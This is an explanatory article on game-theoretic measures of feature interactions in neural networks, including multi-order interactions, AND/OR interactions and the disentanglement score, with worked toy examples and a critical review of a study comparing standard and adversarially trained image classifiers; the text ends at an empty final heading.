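# Measuring whether learned feature interactions in neural networks act consistently across contexts

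## What is a feature interaction, and what counts as its context?

In machine learning, a feature interaction is the part of a model's response to two or more inputs that the separate effects of those inputs do not explain. "Features" here means input variables, such as the words of a sentence, the patches of an image or the columns of a table. A linear model has no interactions, because each variable adds its own amount to the output regardless of the other variables' values. Neural networks are nonlinear and have many interactions. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, give the example "he is a green hand". Neither "green" nor "hand" has much to do with experience, but together they mean a beginner, so a network has to respond to the two words jointly to process the sentence correctly.

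An interaction has both a strength and a direction, which is whether it pushes a given prediction up or down. Researchers have proposed several scores to measure whether that direction stays the same when something around the interaction changes. The main ones come from a single group, led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They are based on cooperative game theory, which studies how to credit the members of a team for what they achieve together.

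### The network as a game

A cooperative game assigns a payoff to every possible subset of its players. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, credits each player with the average amount the player adds on joining the others. To apply this to a network, researchers treat the input variables as players and one number from the network's output as the payoff. For a classifier, the number is usually the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class. For a language model, it is the log-odds of the next token, the word or piece of a word that the model predicts.

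Most networks need a value in every input slot, so a variable can't simply be left out the way a player can be left out of a game. The usual workaround is to mask the variable, replacing its value with a neutral baseline. Let N be the set of all n variables in a sample, and S any subset of N. The masked sample for S keeps the true values of the variables in S and sets the rest to their baselines. The network's output on that sample is v(S), so v(N) is the ordinary output and v(∅) is the output when every variable is at its baseline.

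What counts as neutral depends on the data. Li and Zhang used the dataset average for tables and for photographs of faces and birds, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional point clouds. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), Lou, Yan and colleagues studied language models and replaced a word's embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) with a fixed vector meant to carry no information. The choice of neutral value and the choice of output can both change the results for the same network.

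A set of n variables has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten words but too many to analyze for the pixels of a photograph. Researchers therefore group raw inputs into larger units, so a "variable" in this literature is often a unit that the experimenter chose. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, cut each image into 16 × 16 patches. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, keep ten patches per image, or ten words or phrases per prompt.

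### The effect of a pair

Take two variables i and j, and ask whether j changes what i contributes. Some set S of other variables stays unmasked throughout; this set is the context. Without j, adding i moves the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). With j present, adding i moves it by v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}). Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the pairwise effect:

Δv(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

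Swapping i and j leaves the formula unchanged, so there is no need to decide which variable acts on which. A positive value means each variable raises the other's contribution, and a negative value means each lowers it.

As an example with invented numbers, let v measure how strongly the network favours the meaning "beginner" for the phrase "green hand", with all other words masked. Suppose v is 0 with both words masked, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible, and 1.5 with both visible. "Green" contributes 0.2 alone and 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4 when "hand" is visible. The pairwise effect is the difference, 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2.

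That figure is for the empty context, where everything else is masked. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* that such a comparison ignores the possibility that the joint effect of i and j depends on the other variables. Suppose the sentence also contains the word "painted", which makes a literal hand more likely. The four outputs above still apply when "painted" is masked. When it is visible, suppose the outputs are 0 for "painted" alone, 0.2 with "green" added, 0.1 with "hand" added, and 0.5 with all three words. The pairwise effect of "green" and "hand" is now 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. This is five sixths smaller than in the empty context, although the network, the sentence and the pair are the same.

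A pair in a sample of n variables has 2ⁿ⁻² such contexts. For each m from 0 to n − 2, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, averaged Δv(i, j, S) over all contexts S that contain exactly m variables. They call these averages multi-order interactions, written I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j). Their example is a pair of eyes in a picture of a face. The network receives the eyes with a few scattered pixels when m is small, and within a nearly complete face when m is large.

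Averaging once more, over all the sizes, gives the Shapley interaction index:

index(i, j) = [I⁽⁰⁾(i, j) + I⁽¹⁾(i, j) + … + I⁽ⁿ⁻²⁾(i, j)] / (n − 1)

The game theorists Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced the general index in 1999. For a pair, it equals i's Shapley value when j is always present minus i's Shapley value when j is always absent. With "painted", "green" and "hand" as the only variables, the averages for "green" and "hand" are 1.2 at m = 0 and 0.2 at m = 1, so the index is their mean, 0.7.

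The index gives every context size the same total weight, however many contexts have that size. In a sample of twelve variables, a pair has one empty context and 252 contexts of size five, so the empty context counts as much as those 252 together. *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) also examines the Banzhaf version, which includes each variable with probability one half. This gives all contexts equal weight, so the middle sizes, which have the most contexts, dominate.

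The multi-order averages also add up to the network's output. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) writes v(N) as the sum of v(∅), the solo effect v({i}) − v(∅) of each variable, and every average I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) weighted by (n − 1 − m)/(n(n − 1)). The sum includes each pair twice, as (i, j) and as (j, i). The weights shrink as m grows, so a pair's interactions in small contexts get more weight in the total.

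For images, researchers estimate these averages by sampling rather than computing them exactly. Deng and colleagues used 50 images per dataset, 200 pairs of nearby patches in each image, and 100 random contexts for each pair at each context size. When they repeated the sampling, the relative differences in estimated interaction strength were below 0.05 for redrawn contexts and below 0.1 for redrawn pairs.

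An average interaction can be small because the pair barely interacts in any context, or because it interacts strongly in opposite directions that cancel, and the average alone doesn't show which. This matters for the best-known result about multi-order interactions. In image, text, point-cloud and tabular networks, Deng and colleagues found strong averages when m was close to 0 or n, and weak ones in between. They took absolute values only after averaging over contexts, so cancellation may account for part of the dip. They attribute the dip to a different cancellation, which happens during training. The number of contexts of size m is largest at intermediate values of m, and if the gradients from different contexts point in unrelated directions, they largely offset one another, leaving little for the network to learn from.

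### AND and OR interactions

A second family of measures drops the pair and gives a single number to each whole set of variables. The AND interaction of a set S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of variables in S. Game theorists know this quantity as the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi. The alternating signs strip out whatever smaller sets already explain. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes the remainder as the additional benefit that the variables in S bring together, over what they bring singly or in smaller patterns. The phrase "take it easy" is the stock example: mask any one of the three words and the effect of the phrase disappears.

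For two variables the formula reduces to the pairwise effect in the empty context, so I({green, hand}) = 1.2. For all three words in the invented example it gives

0.5 − (0.2 + 0.1 + 1.5) + (0 + 0.2 + 0.1) − 0 = −1.0.

The sign is negative because the toy network corrects for "painted" by cancelling most of the push towards "beginner" when the three words appear together.

AND interactions add up exactly to the network's output. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) proved in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that v(S) equals the sum of I(T) over all subsets T of S, for every one of the 2ⁿ masked versions of a sample. In the example, the non-zero terms are 0.2 for "green", 0.1 for "hand", 1.2 for the pair and −1.0 for the triple, and they sum to 0.5, the output with all three words visible. Any function can be written as an exact sum of this kind, which is one reason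 to be careful about calling the terms "concepts", as several of these papers do.

An OR interaction is an effect that appears when at least one variable in a set is present. In an example from Li and Zhang's *Technical Note* (2023), either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to turn a film review negative. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) shows that an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped. The OR formula uses the same alternating sum as the AND formula, but with a minus sign in front and v(T) replaced by v(N \ T), the output when only the variables in T are masked.

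The pairwise effects and the AND interactions are two views of the same numbers, and one identity connects them:

Δv(i, j, S) = Σ I(T ∪ {i, j}), summed over all subsets T of S.

Ren and colleagues prove a more general version. For a pair, each of the four outputs in Δv(i, j, S) is a sum of AND interactions. An interaction that contains neither i nor j appears in all four sums, twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so it cancels. One that contains i but not j appears in v(S ∪ {i, j}) with a plus sign and in v(S ∪ {i}) with a minus sign, so it cancels too, as does one that contains j but not i. Only the interactions that contain both variables remain. In the example, the effect of "green" and "hand" next to "painted" is 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, as before.

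A pair's effect can therefore vary with the surrounding variables only if larger AND interactions contain that pair. Without them, Δv(i, j, S) is the same in every context. For the effect to change sign, the larger interactions must outweigh the pair's own interaction. If the triple had been worth −1.5, "green" and "hand" would have pushed towards "beginner" on their own, but away from it next to "painted".

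Redundancy alone can produce this kind of variation. Suppose any of the words "boring", "disappointing" and "dull" lowers a review's score from 0 to −1, and further negative words have no effect. With "dull" masked, the pairwise effect of "boring" and "disappointing" is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 1, because together they lower the score by 1 rather than 2. With "dull" visible, it is −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The rule is a single OR interaction, but expressed in AND interactions it includes a three-word term of −1, so the pair's effect depends on whether "dull" is visible.

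### Other variables, other samples, other networks

So far "context" has meant the other unmasked variables of one sample, as in Ren and colleagues' work on robustness. Two other things can change around an interaction, and the first is the sample. Li and Zhang compute I(S) for the same set S in many samples of a category and check whether the effect keeps its sign. This comparison requires S to refer to the same thing in every sample. That holds for the columns of a table and the labelled parts of a motorbike, but often not for pixel positions. As Ren and colleagues note, the pixels that show a cat's head in one picture probably form no meaningful pattern in a picture of a bus.

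Comparing samples also tests only whether an effect persists when the variables in S take different values, such as another person's eyes and nose. It does not test whether the effect persists when the variables outside S change, because the formula for I(S) uses only outputs in which all of those variables are masked. If the baseline values are fixed, then for a given network and output class, two samples with the same values inside S must give the same I(S), however much they differ elsewhere. Some set-ups are partial exceptions. In their experiments on ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues analyse ten of 25 blocks and leave the other fifteen visible throughout, so that part of the surroundings does change from picture to picture.

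The trained network can also change while the sample stays fixed, so the variables and their values are identical but the function v differs. Lou and colleagues give two language models the same prompt and count an interaction as shared if it has the same sign in both and is salient in both, meaning that its absolute effect passes a chosen threshold. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, apply the same test to a network and a second one trained on the test data.

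An interaction that is consistent in one of these comparisons may not be consistent in another. For example, the effect of "green" and "hand" together could have the same sign in a hundred language models, yet largely disappear in all of them when the text also contains "painted".

These papers use the word "order" for two different quantities. In the work on pairwise effects, including the 2020 technical note, the robustness paper and both papers by Deng and colleagues, order means m, the number of other variables present while the experimenter measures a pair. In the work on AND and OR interactions by Lou and colleagues, He and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, it means |S|, the number of variables in the interaction itself. To distinguish them, we can call m the "context size" and |S| the "interaction size".

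The difference is more than an offset of two because, by the identity above, an AND interaction of two variables contributes to that pair's effect at every context size, from 0 to n − 2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in the technical note, where they describe I⁽²⁾(i, j) as a mixture and define a separate "purified" quantity to undo the mixing. The robustness paper reports that adversarial attacks (small, deliberate changes to an image that make a network misclassify it) mainly affect "high-order" interactions, meaning pairs measured with most of the image visible. He and colleagues report that "high-order" interactions transfer poorly to new data, but they mean interactions among many variables, so neither finding implies the other.

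## How does the disentanglement score work, and what does it give on simple functions?

A pair's average interaction can hide positive and negative effects that cancel out. The disentanglement score, which Ren and colleagues introduced in their work on adversarial robustness, measures how much of the effect is left after this cancellation. For each context size, it compares the average of the pair's effects with the average of their absolute values.

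### The formula

For context size m, the score is

D(m) = average over samples x and pairs (i, j) of: | average of Δv(i, j, S) | / average of | Δv(i, j, S) |

Both averages inside the fraction run over all contexts S that contain exactly m of the other n − 2 variables.

The disentanglement score D(m) is built from pair ratios. The pair ratio for a pair (i, j) in one sample is calculated from the pair's effects in every context of size m. Its numerator is the absolute value of the average effect, which is the multi-order average I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j). Its denominator is the average of the effects' absolute values. D(m) is the mean of the pair ratios over all pairs in each sample, and then over all samples.

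The score is the average of the pairs' ratios, so every pair has the same weight, however weakly it interacts. Suppose one pair has effects of 10 and 10 in its two contexts, and another has 0.01 and −0.01. Their ratios are 1 and 0, so the score is 0.5. Averaging the numerators and denominators separately over both pairs and then dividing would give 0.999, because the second pair's effects are negligible.

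The score also doesn't measure direction. If a pair's effects are all positive in one photograph and all negative in the next, its ratio is 1 in both, so the average is 1. The average is also 1 if one pair's effects are all positive and another's are all negative within the same photograph. D(m) therefore tests whether effects stay consistent as the other unmasked variables change, but not across samples or networks. The score doesn't measure strength either, because multiplying the network's output by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten.

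### Why the score lies between 0 and 1

Let P be the sum of a pair's positive effects over all contexts of size m, and let Q be the sum of the absolute values of its negative effects. The number of contexts is the same above and below the line, so it cancels:

pair ratio = |P − Q| / (P + Q)

P and Q are never negative, so |P − Q| cannot exceed P + Q, and the ratio lies between 0 and 1. An average of these ratios does too. The ratio is 1 when exactly one of P and Q is zero, which means that all nonzero effects have the same sign. It is 0 when P and Q are equal and nonzero. If every effect is zero, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

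If all the effects have the same magnitude and a share p of them is positive, the ratio becomes |p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|. An even split gives 0, a 60–40 split gives 0.2, and a 90–10 split gives 0.8. A ratio of 0.5 means that three quarters of the contexts agree, not half.

When the magnitudes differ, the ratio depends on the total size of the positive and negative effects, not on how many contexts have each sign. The larger side accounts for (1 + ratio)/2 of the total absolute effect. For example, if one context has an effect of 100 and nine contexts each have an effect of −1, the ratio is 91/109, or about 0.83, and the average effect is positive even though nine of the ten effects are negative.

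Ren and colleagues interpret a value near 1 as a sign that almost all of a pair's effects push the output the same way, and a value near 0 as a sign that most of them cancel. They reason that the network's output decomposes into multi-order averages, so effects that cancel within an average contribute nothing to the output, while effects with the same sign jointly promote or suppress the category. They call this property "discrimination power", a name Li and Zhang later gave to a different score.

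They also conclude that interactions with a high score "relatively purely describe specific categories", while those with a low score represent diverse categories. This doesn't follow from the formula alone. The output v is the log-probability of a single category, and the score uses only that category's interactions, so it can't show whether several categories share an interaction. A negative pairwise effect isn't evidence against the category either, because it can occur when both patches favour the category. Suppose two patches of a bird's red breast each raise the log-probability of the correct species by 1 when shown alone, but together raise it by only 1.5. Their pairwise effect is then −0.5. A pair with mixed signs may be redundant in some contexts and complementary in others.

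### Perfect, mixed and partial consistency

In the paper's one toy case, a pair's effects are positive in every context of size m, so its ratio at that size is 1. The functions in the table below are small enough to check by hand and are not from the paper.

Each function has four inputs, which equal 1 when visible and 0 when masked. The pair (1, 2) has one context at m = 0 (the empty set), two at m = 1 ({3} and {4}, in that order in the table) and one at m = 2 ({3, 4}).

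| Function v | Effect at m = 0 | Effects at m = 1 | Effect at m = 2 | Pair ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | −1, 1 | −1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 if an odd number of the four inputs is visible, else 0 | −2 | 2, 2 | −2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 if an odd number of the first three inputs is visible, else 0 | −2 | 2, −2 | 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 if at least two of the four inputs are visible, else 0 | 1 | −1, −1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0/0 |

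The pair's effect is easier to compute for the two polynomials because each product's coefficient is the AND interaction of its variables. In context S, the effect is the sum of the coefficients of all products that contain both x₁ and x₂ and whose other variables, if any, are all in S.

The function x₁x₂ is perfectly consistent, because the pair has an effect of 1 whatever else is visible. The other five pairs never interact, so their ratios are 0/0, and the formula for D(m) doesn't specify how to handle them. Leaving them out gives a score of 1, while counting them as 0 gives 1/6. Exact zeros should be rare in a trained network, but many pairs may have effects close to zero. The ratios of these pairs can be anything from 0 to 1, and they count as much as the ratios of the strongest pairs.

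In x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃, the third input reverses the pair's effect. At m = 1, the effect is 1 − 2 = −1 when the context is x₃ and 1 when it is x₄. The average is 0 and the average absolute value is 1, so the ratio is 0. The ratio is 1 at both m = 0 and m = 2, although the effect is positive at m = 0 and negative at m = 2. This is because each of these sizes has only one context, which leaves no other effect to compare. For the same reason, D(0) and D(n − 2) are 1 for every function whenever they are defined, so only the sizes in between can show whether an effect is consistent.

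The ratio also depends on how often the reversing variable turns up. Let us keep the same function but add inputs that have no effect on it, until there are n in total. A share m/(n − 2) of the contexts of size m contain x₃, and the effects are all 1 or −1, so the ratio is

|1 − 2m/(n − 2)|

Ren and colleagues divide an image into n = 256 squares. For this n, the score is about 0.80 at m = 25, 0 at m = 127 and 0.80 again at m = 229, so a single reversing variable produces a V-shaped curve. Because the function follows the same rule at every context size, a low value in the middle of such a curve doesn't mean that the function treats medium-sized contexts differently.

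Inputs 1 and 3 have an effect of −2 when x₂ is visible and no effect when it is masked. Their ratio at m = 1 is 1, because a missing effect doesn't count against consistency. Inputs 2 and 3 also have a ratio of 1. D(1) is the average over the three pairs with a defined ratio, which is 2/3 even though the first pair is as inconsistent as possible.

For a partial case with three different effects, we need at least three contexts of the same size, and therefore five inputs. Take

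v = x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₂x₃ − 3x₁x₂x₅

At m = 1, the effects of inputs 1 and 2 are 3 with x₃ as the context, 1 with x₄ and −2 with x₅. Their average is 2/3 and their average absolute value is 2, so the ratio is 1/3. At m = 2, the effects are 3, 0 and −2, which gives a ratio of 1/5. At m = 3, the coefficients add up to zero, so the ratio is undefined. The pair ratio is 1, 1/3, 1/5 and 0/0 for m = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

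### Parity

The third function in the table is parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs is visible and 0 otherwise. Showing or hiding any one input changes the output, and whether the output rises or falls depends on all the other inputs. We might therefore expect parity to have a very low consistency score.

With all other inputs masked, the effect of inputs 1 and 2 is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. With one other input visible, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, and with both others visible, it is −2. The two contexts at m = 1 give the same value, and the other sizes have only one context each, so the ratio is 1 at every size, even though the sign flips each time another input becomes visible.

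The score is 1 despite these flips because it compares only contexts of equal size. If we pool the sizes with equal weight, as the Shapley interaction index does, the average effect is (−2 + 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3 and the average absolute effect is 2, so the ratio is 1/3. If we give each of the four contexts equal weight, as in the Banzhaf version, the effects sum to zero, so the ratio is 0.

Parity also poses a problem for the argument that links the score to the output. In the decomposition of v(N), the solo effects of the four inputs add 4, and the pairs add −6 at m = 0, 4 at m = 1 and −2 at m = 2, for a total of 0. Effects at different context sizes partly cancel, even though D(m) is 1 at each size. The signed averages I⁽ᵐ⁾(1, 2), which are −2, 2 and −2, show the sign flips, so it would be useful to report these averages for individual pairs alongside the score.

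The fourth function is the parity of the first three inputs, and the fourth input has no effect. For the pair (1, 2), making input 3 visible changes the effect from −2 to 2, while making input 4 visible leaves it at −2. These two effects cancel, so the ratio at m = 1 is 0. By symmetry, it is also 0 for the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 3). Zhang and colleagues state that a variable with no joint effects has an average multi-order interaction of zero with every other variable, at every context size. The three pairs that contain input 4 therefore give 0/0, and D(1) over the remaining pairs is 0.

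If we remove the fourth input, each pair of the remaining three variables has only one context at m = 0 and one at m = 1, so the score is 1 at both sizes. Adding an input that has no effect on the output therefore reduces D(1) from 1 to 0. For parity, the number of relevant variables in a context determines the direction of the interaction. Contexts of the same size contain the same number of relevant variables when every input matters, but may not when one input is irrelevant. Photographs are probably closer to the case with an irrelevant input, because they have patches of background that may contribute little to the classification.

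The perfect score of the four-input parity is an instance of a more general result. Suppose the output depends only on how many inputs are visible, so that v(S) = g(|S|) for some function g. Then

Δv(i, j, S) = g(m + 2) − 2g(m + 1) + g(m)

for every context of size m. All of these effects are identical, so the ratio is 1 unless they are all zero.

The last function in the table, the majority function, belongs to the same family. It is 1 when at least half of the inputs are visible. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) criticises the Shapley interaction index for being zero for every pair in this function, even though the output depends entirely on inputs acting together. The table shows why with four inputs. When no other input is visible, both members of the pair are needed to reach the threshold of two, so the pair's effect is 1. When one other input is visible, either member is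 enough, and the effect is −1. When two others are visible, the threshold is already met, and the effect is 0. These effects average to zero over the three cases.

*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) uses the same example and notes that the Banzhaf index of each pair is negative. For four inputs, it is (1 − 1 − 1 + 0)/4 = −1/4. The disentanglement score avoids this kind of cancellation because it is computed separately for each context size. It is 1 at m = 0 and at m = 1, which correctly shows that the pair interacts uniformly at each size. But because the sizes are scored separately, the score does not show that the pair changes from complementary to redundant as the context grows.

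### Functions that always score 1

Some functions score 1 at every context size where the ratio is defined, however many irrelevant inputs they have. The most important are supermodular functions, which have increasing returns, meaning that adding a variable to a set raises the output by at least as much as adding it to any subset of that set. Submodular functions have diminishing returns. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) illustrates diminishing returns with friendship, where a new friend adds less the more friends a person already has.

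It is enough to compare sets that differ by one variable. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) states the condition for a submodular function as

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})

for every set S and every two variables i and j outside it. Moving all the terms to the right-hand side gives Δv(i, j, S) ≤ 0. For a supermodular function the inequality is reversed, so a function is supermodular exactly when no pairwise effect is negative in any context. In the notation above, Q is then zero for every pair and the ratio is P/P = 1, unless P is zero too. Submodular functions score 1 as well, because for them P is zero. The toy case of Ren and colleagues is a slightly stricter form of the supermodular condition, applied to one pair at one context size.

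Any sum of products of 0/1 inputs is supermodular if the coefficients of all products of two or more inputs are positive, because every pairwise effect is then either zero or a sum of positive coefficients. Bilmes also notes that a convex function of the number of visible inputs is supermodular, and a concave function is submodular. For example, squaring the number gives every pair an effect of 2 in every context, while taking the square root of the number gives every pair a negative effect that shrinks towards zero as the context grows.

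In the film-review rule from the previous section, any one of three negative words is enough to lower the review's score. This rule is also supermodular. Its pairwise effects are all 0 or 1, however many neutral words we add, so the pair ratio is 1 wherever it is defined. Redundancy can change the strength of a pair's effect without lowering the pair's score.

A score of 1 does not show that a function is supermodular or submodular. Parity and x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ are neither. In the second function, the pair (x₁, x₂) always has a positive effect and the pair (x₃, x₄) always has a negative effect.

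Bilmes gives a more natural example, in which the output is what a typical person would pay in the morning for some combination of coffee, tea, milk and lemon. Coffee and tea are substitutes and tea and lemon are complements, whether the pair is on its own or next to either of the other two items. Lemon and milk don't affect each other's value on their own, but become substitutes once there is tea, since nobody wants both in the same cup. The other relationships in the example imply that lemon and milk remain independent next to coffee. All three pairs therefore have a ratio of 1 at m = 1, although Bilmes points out that the function as a whole is neither supermodular nor submodular.

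A pair's ratio can be below 1 only if the pair belongs to AND interactions of both signs. Its effect in any context is a sum of AND interactions that contain it, so if these all had the same sign, every effect would too. The function x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃ is the sum of a supermodular part, x₁x₂, and a submodular part, −2x₁x₂x₃. For inputs 1 and 2, each part alone has a ratio of 1 at m = 1, but their sum has a ratio of 0. Having both signs does not guarantee a ratio below 1. If the coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ were −0.5 instead of −2, the pair's effects at m = 1 would be 0.5 and 1, and the ratio would be 1.

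## What did the score show on standard and adversarially trained image networks?

An adversarial attack produces slightly altered inputs called adversarial examples. In adversarial training, developers generate them throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly. By 2021 this was the most widely used defence, but it was unclear why it worked. Ren and colleagues devised the disentanglement score D(m) to help explain why.

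### The comparison

Ren and colleagues compared pairs of networks with the same architecture, one trained normally and the other adversarially. According to their plot labels, five pairs classified ImageNet photographs (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Wide-ResNet50-4, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16), and two classified the smaller pictures in Tiny ImageNet (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34). All are convolutional networks, which were then the usual design for images.

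The output v was the log-probability of the photograph's true category. The researchers divided each image into a 16 × 16 grid, giving 256 variables, and masked a square by replacing it with the average value over many images. They sampled 200 of the 32,640 possible pairs of squares, and 100 contexts for each pair at each context size. Since each pairwise effect requires four outputs, this required 80,000 masked images per photograph and context size. The sample is still small, because each pair has more than 10⁷⁵ medium-sized contexts. With only 100 of them, even effects of random sign would give a ratio somewhat above zero.

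The adversarially trained networks scored higher than the standard ones, most clearly in small contexts. Ren and colleagues show the scores as curves from m = 0.1n to m = 0.95n but state no values in the text, so the exact size of the difference is unknown. Both networks in each pair have the same architecture and dataset, so the difference probably comes from the training. It is harder to establish whether the higher scores explain the adversarially trained networks' robustness.

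The paper proposes an explanation based on the finding that attacks mainly change pairwise effects measured with most of the image visible. It suggests that adversarial training makes small-context interactions specific to one category. Large-context interactions consist of small-context ones, so an attacker has to build the wrong category from pieces already in the image. In the paper's example, a photograph shows a peacock in a garden. If the small pieces clearly represent peacock and greenery, they are difficult to combine into a bicycle, so the attack has to change the pieces themselves.

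### Where attacks change the response

The attacks used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that most harms the prediction. Ren and colleagues allowed each pixel to move by at most 32/255 of its range, and adjusted the attacks to have about the same effect on every network's output. In the standard ResNet-18, the average pairwise effect at m = 0.95n fell from 0.01 to −0.059. Below m = 0.5n, the averages fell only slightly.

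For ResNet-18, they also give the change at each of eleven context sizes as a share of the total change. Five of the eleven are:

| Context size | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| 0.5n | 0.021 | 0.095 |
| 0.7n | 0.066 | 0.100 |
| 0.9n | 0.219 | 0.144 |
| 0.95n | 0.383 | 0.160 |

The change is concentrated in the largest contexts in the standard network and spread much more widely in the adversarially trained one. How much each context size contributes to the drop in the output also depends on its weight in the decomposition of v(N), where an average at m = 0.1n has about nineteen times the weight of one at m = 0.95n. If we multiply the shares by these weights, using only the nine evenly spaced sizes from 0.1n to 0.9n, contexts up to half the image account for about 29% of the change in the standard network and 62% in the adversarially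 trained one. This calculation ignores the signs of the changes, which the shares leave out. So the claim that attacks mainly work through large contexts holds for the standard network, but not for the adversarially trained one. Ren and colleagues report the same contrast from their own weighted curves.

The concentration in large contexts is fairly robust. When the researchers varied the attack from 4 to 32 steps, the change at 0.95n stayed at least four times as large as the change at 0.7n. The pattern also held when they masked squares with zeros instead of averages, and in a ResNet-50 trained with randomised smoothing, a defence that relies on noisy copies of the input. They used the zero masks only to check the effects of attacks, so this check doesn't show that the result for D(m) is equally insensitive to masking.

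It is less clear what the observation implies about the network's features. An attack optimises its changes for the complete image. Nearly all of those changes are present when 95% of the squares are visible, but most are hidden behind baseline values when only 10% are. We would therefore expect small-context effects to move less even if the attack had no special connection with complex patterns. This may explain much of the observation, but it can't explain all of it, because the attacks on adversarially trained networks were also optimised for complete images and had a different profile.

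The paper's theoretical argument comes close to this. Ren and colleagues prove that the multi-order average equals a conditional mutual information, which measures the information the two variables share about the prediction once the context is known. The proof takes v to be the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, whereas the experiments use the log-probability of one category. The result is also an identity and does not by itself imply anything about attacks. The paper bases its conclusion that large contexts suffer more on an informal remark that they contain more altered pixels.

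A further experiment tried to undo attacks by removing large contexts. The researchers took adversarial images that had fooled a network and replaced a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels with the average of their surroundings. For the standard ResNet-18, this corrected 20%, 36% and 44% of the classifications, respectively. Masking one large square, a quarter of the image, corrected only 7%. The researchers infer that the vulnerability lies in the large-context interactions, which random removal destroys. But replacing a pixel also erases the attacker's change to it, and a large square may hide the object. A simpler explanation is that adversarial changes may be delicate, so that many kinds of random disturbance spoil them. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also points to this explanation. It reports that random noise, which removes no part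 of the image, substantially improves performance under attack when the model's image encoder has had no adversarial training.

### From consistent to category-specific

In the second step of their argument, Ren and colleagues interpret a high D(m) score as a sign that interactions are specific to a category. Their example is a photograph of a red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck. Interactions between patches of blue water may be common to many categories, while those on the bird's head are distinctive.

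The score uses only one category's output, so it can't distinguish an effect specific to that category from one shared with other categories. Two squares of water could have the same positive effect on "merganser" in every context, giving a ratio of 1, and also have that effect on several other water birds.

The choice of output gives the interpretation some support. A log-probability depends on how the true category's raw score compares with all the others, so D(m) leaves out any effect that an interaction has equally on every raw score. It still includes effects shared by only some categories, and an attacker looking for a plausible wrong answer would probably start with those.

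A direct test would compare how the same pairs affect the outputs for several categories. If adversarial training makes interactions more specific, pairs that favour "merganser" should favour other birds less often than they do in a standard network. Ren and colleagues measured interactions for other categories, but to see how attacks changed them, not to calculate D(m).

Adversarial training could raise the score in at least one other way. It penalises strong reactions to small changes in the input, and a network that reacts less strongly may also respond more evenly when squares appear and disappear. A pair's effect would then vary less between contexts, which would make the network's interactions more consistent without making any of them more specific to a category. In that case, it would be odd to say the consistency caused the robustness, since both would come from the weaker reactions.

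The comparison can't show whether consistency itself protects a network, because adversarial training changes both the score and the robustness. Researchers could test this by rewarding a high D(m) during ordinary training and then attacking the trained network. They could also check whether, among adversarially trained networks, those with higher scores resist attacks better.

### Building a bicycle from a peacock

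The last step assumes that small-context interactions limit what an attacker can do in large contexts. This has some mathematical basis, because the small AND interactions behind a pair's effect in small contexts also contribute to its effect in large ones. But larger AND interactions contribute there too, and the smaller ones don't determine their values. An attack can in principle reverse the total by changing only the large ones. Something like this seems to happen in the standard ResNet-18, where small-context effects barely change. For the peacock argument to work, adversarial training would have to restrict the larger interactions as well, and a high D(m) in small contexts doesn't show that it does.

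If the argument is correct, an attack that changes a network's classification from "peacock" to "bicycle" should strengthen the large-context interactions for "bicycle" less in an adversarially trained network than in a standard one. Ren and colleagues found that attacks significantly increased large-context interactions for the wrong category, but they don't compare the two kinds of network when discussing this result.

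As further evidence, Ren and colleagues tried to reverse attacks by running them again with the true category as the target. For the standard ResNet-18, this increased the adversarial image's average distance from the original from 9.72 to 13.57. For the adversarially trained version, it reduced the distance from 18.69 to 11.45. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 behaved similarly. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the role of small contexts, whose interactions they expect to transfer more easily from one context to another. The result shows that attacks on adversarially trained networks are easier to undo, but the experiment did not use D(m) or measure what the pieces represent, so other explanations fit the result equally well.

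### What later work kept

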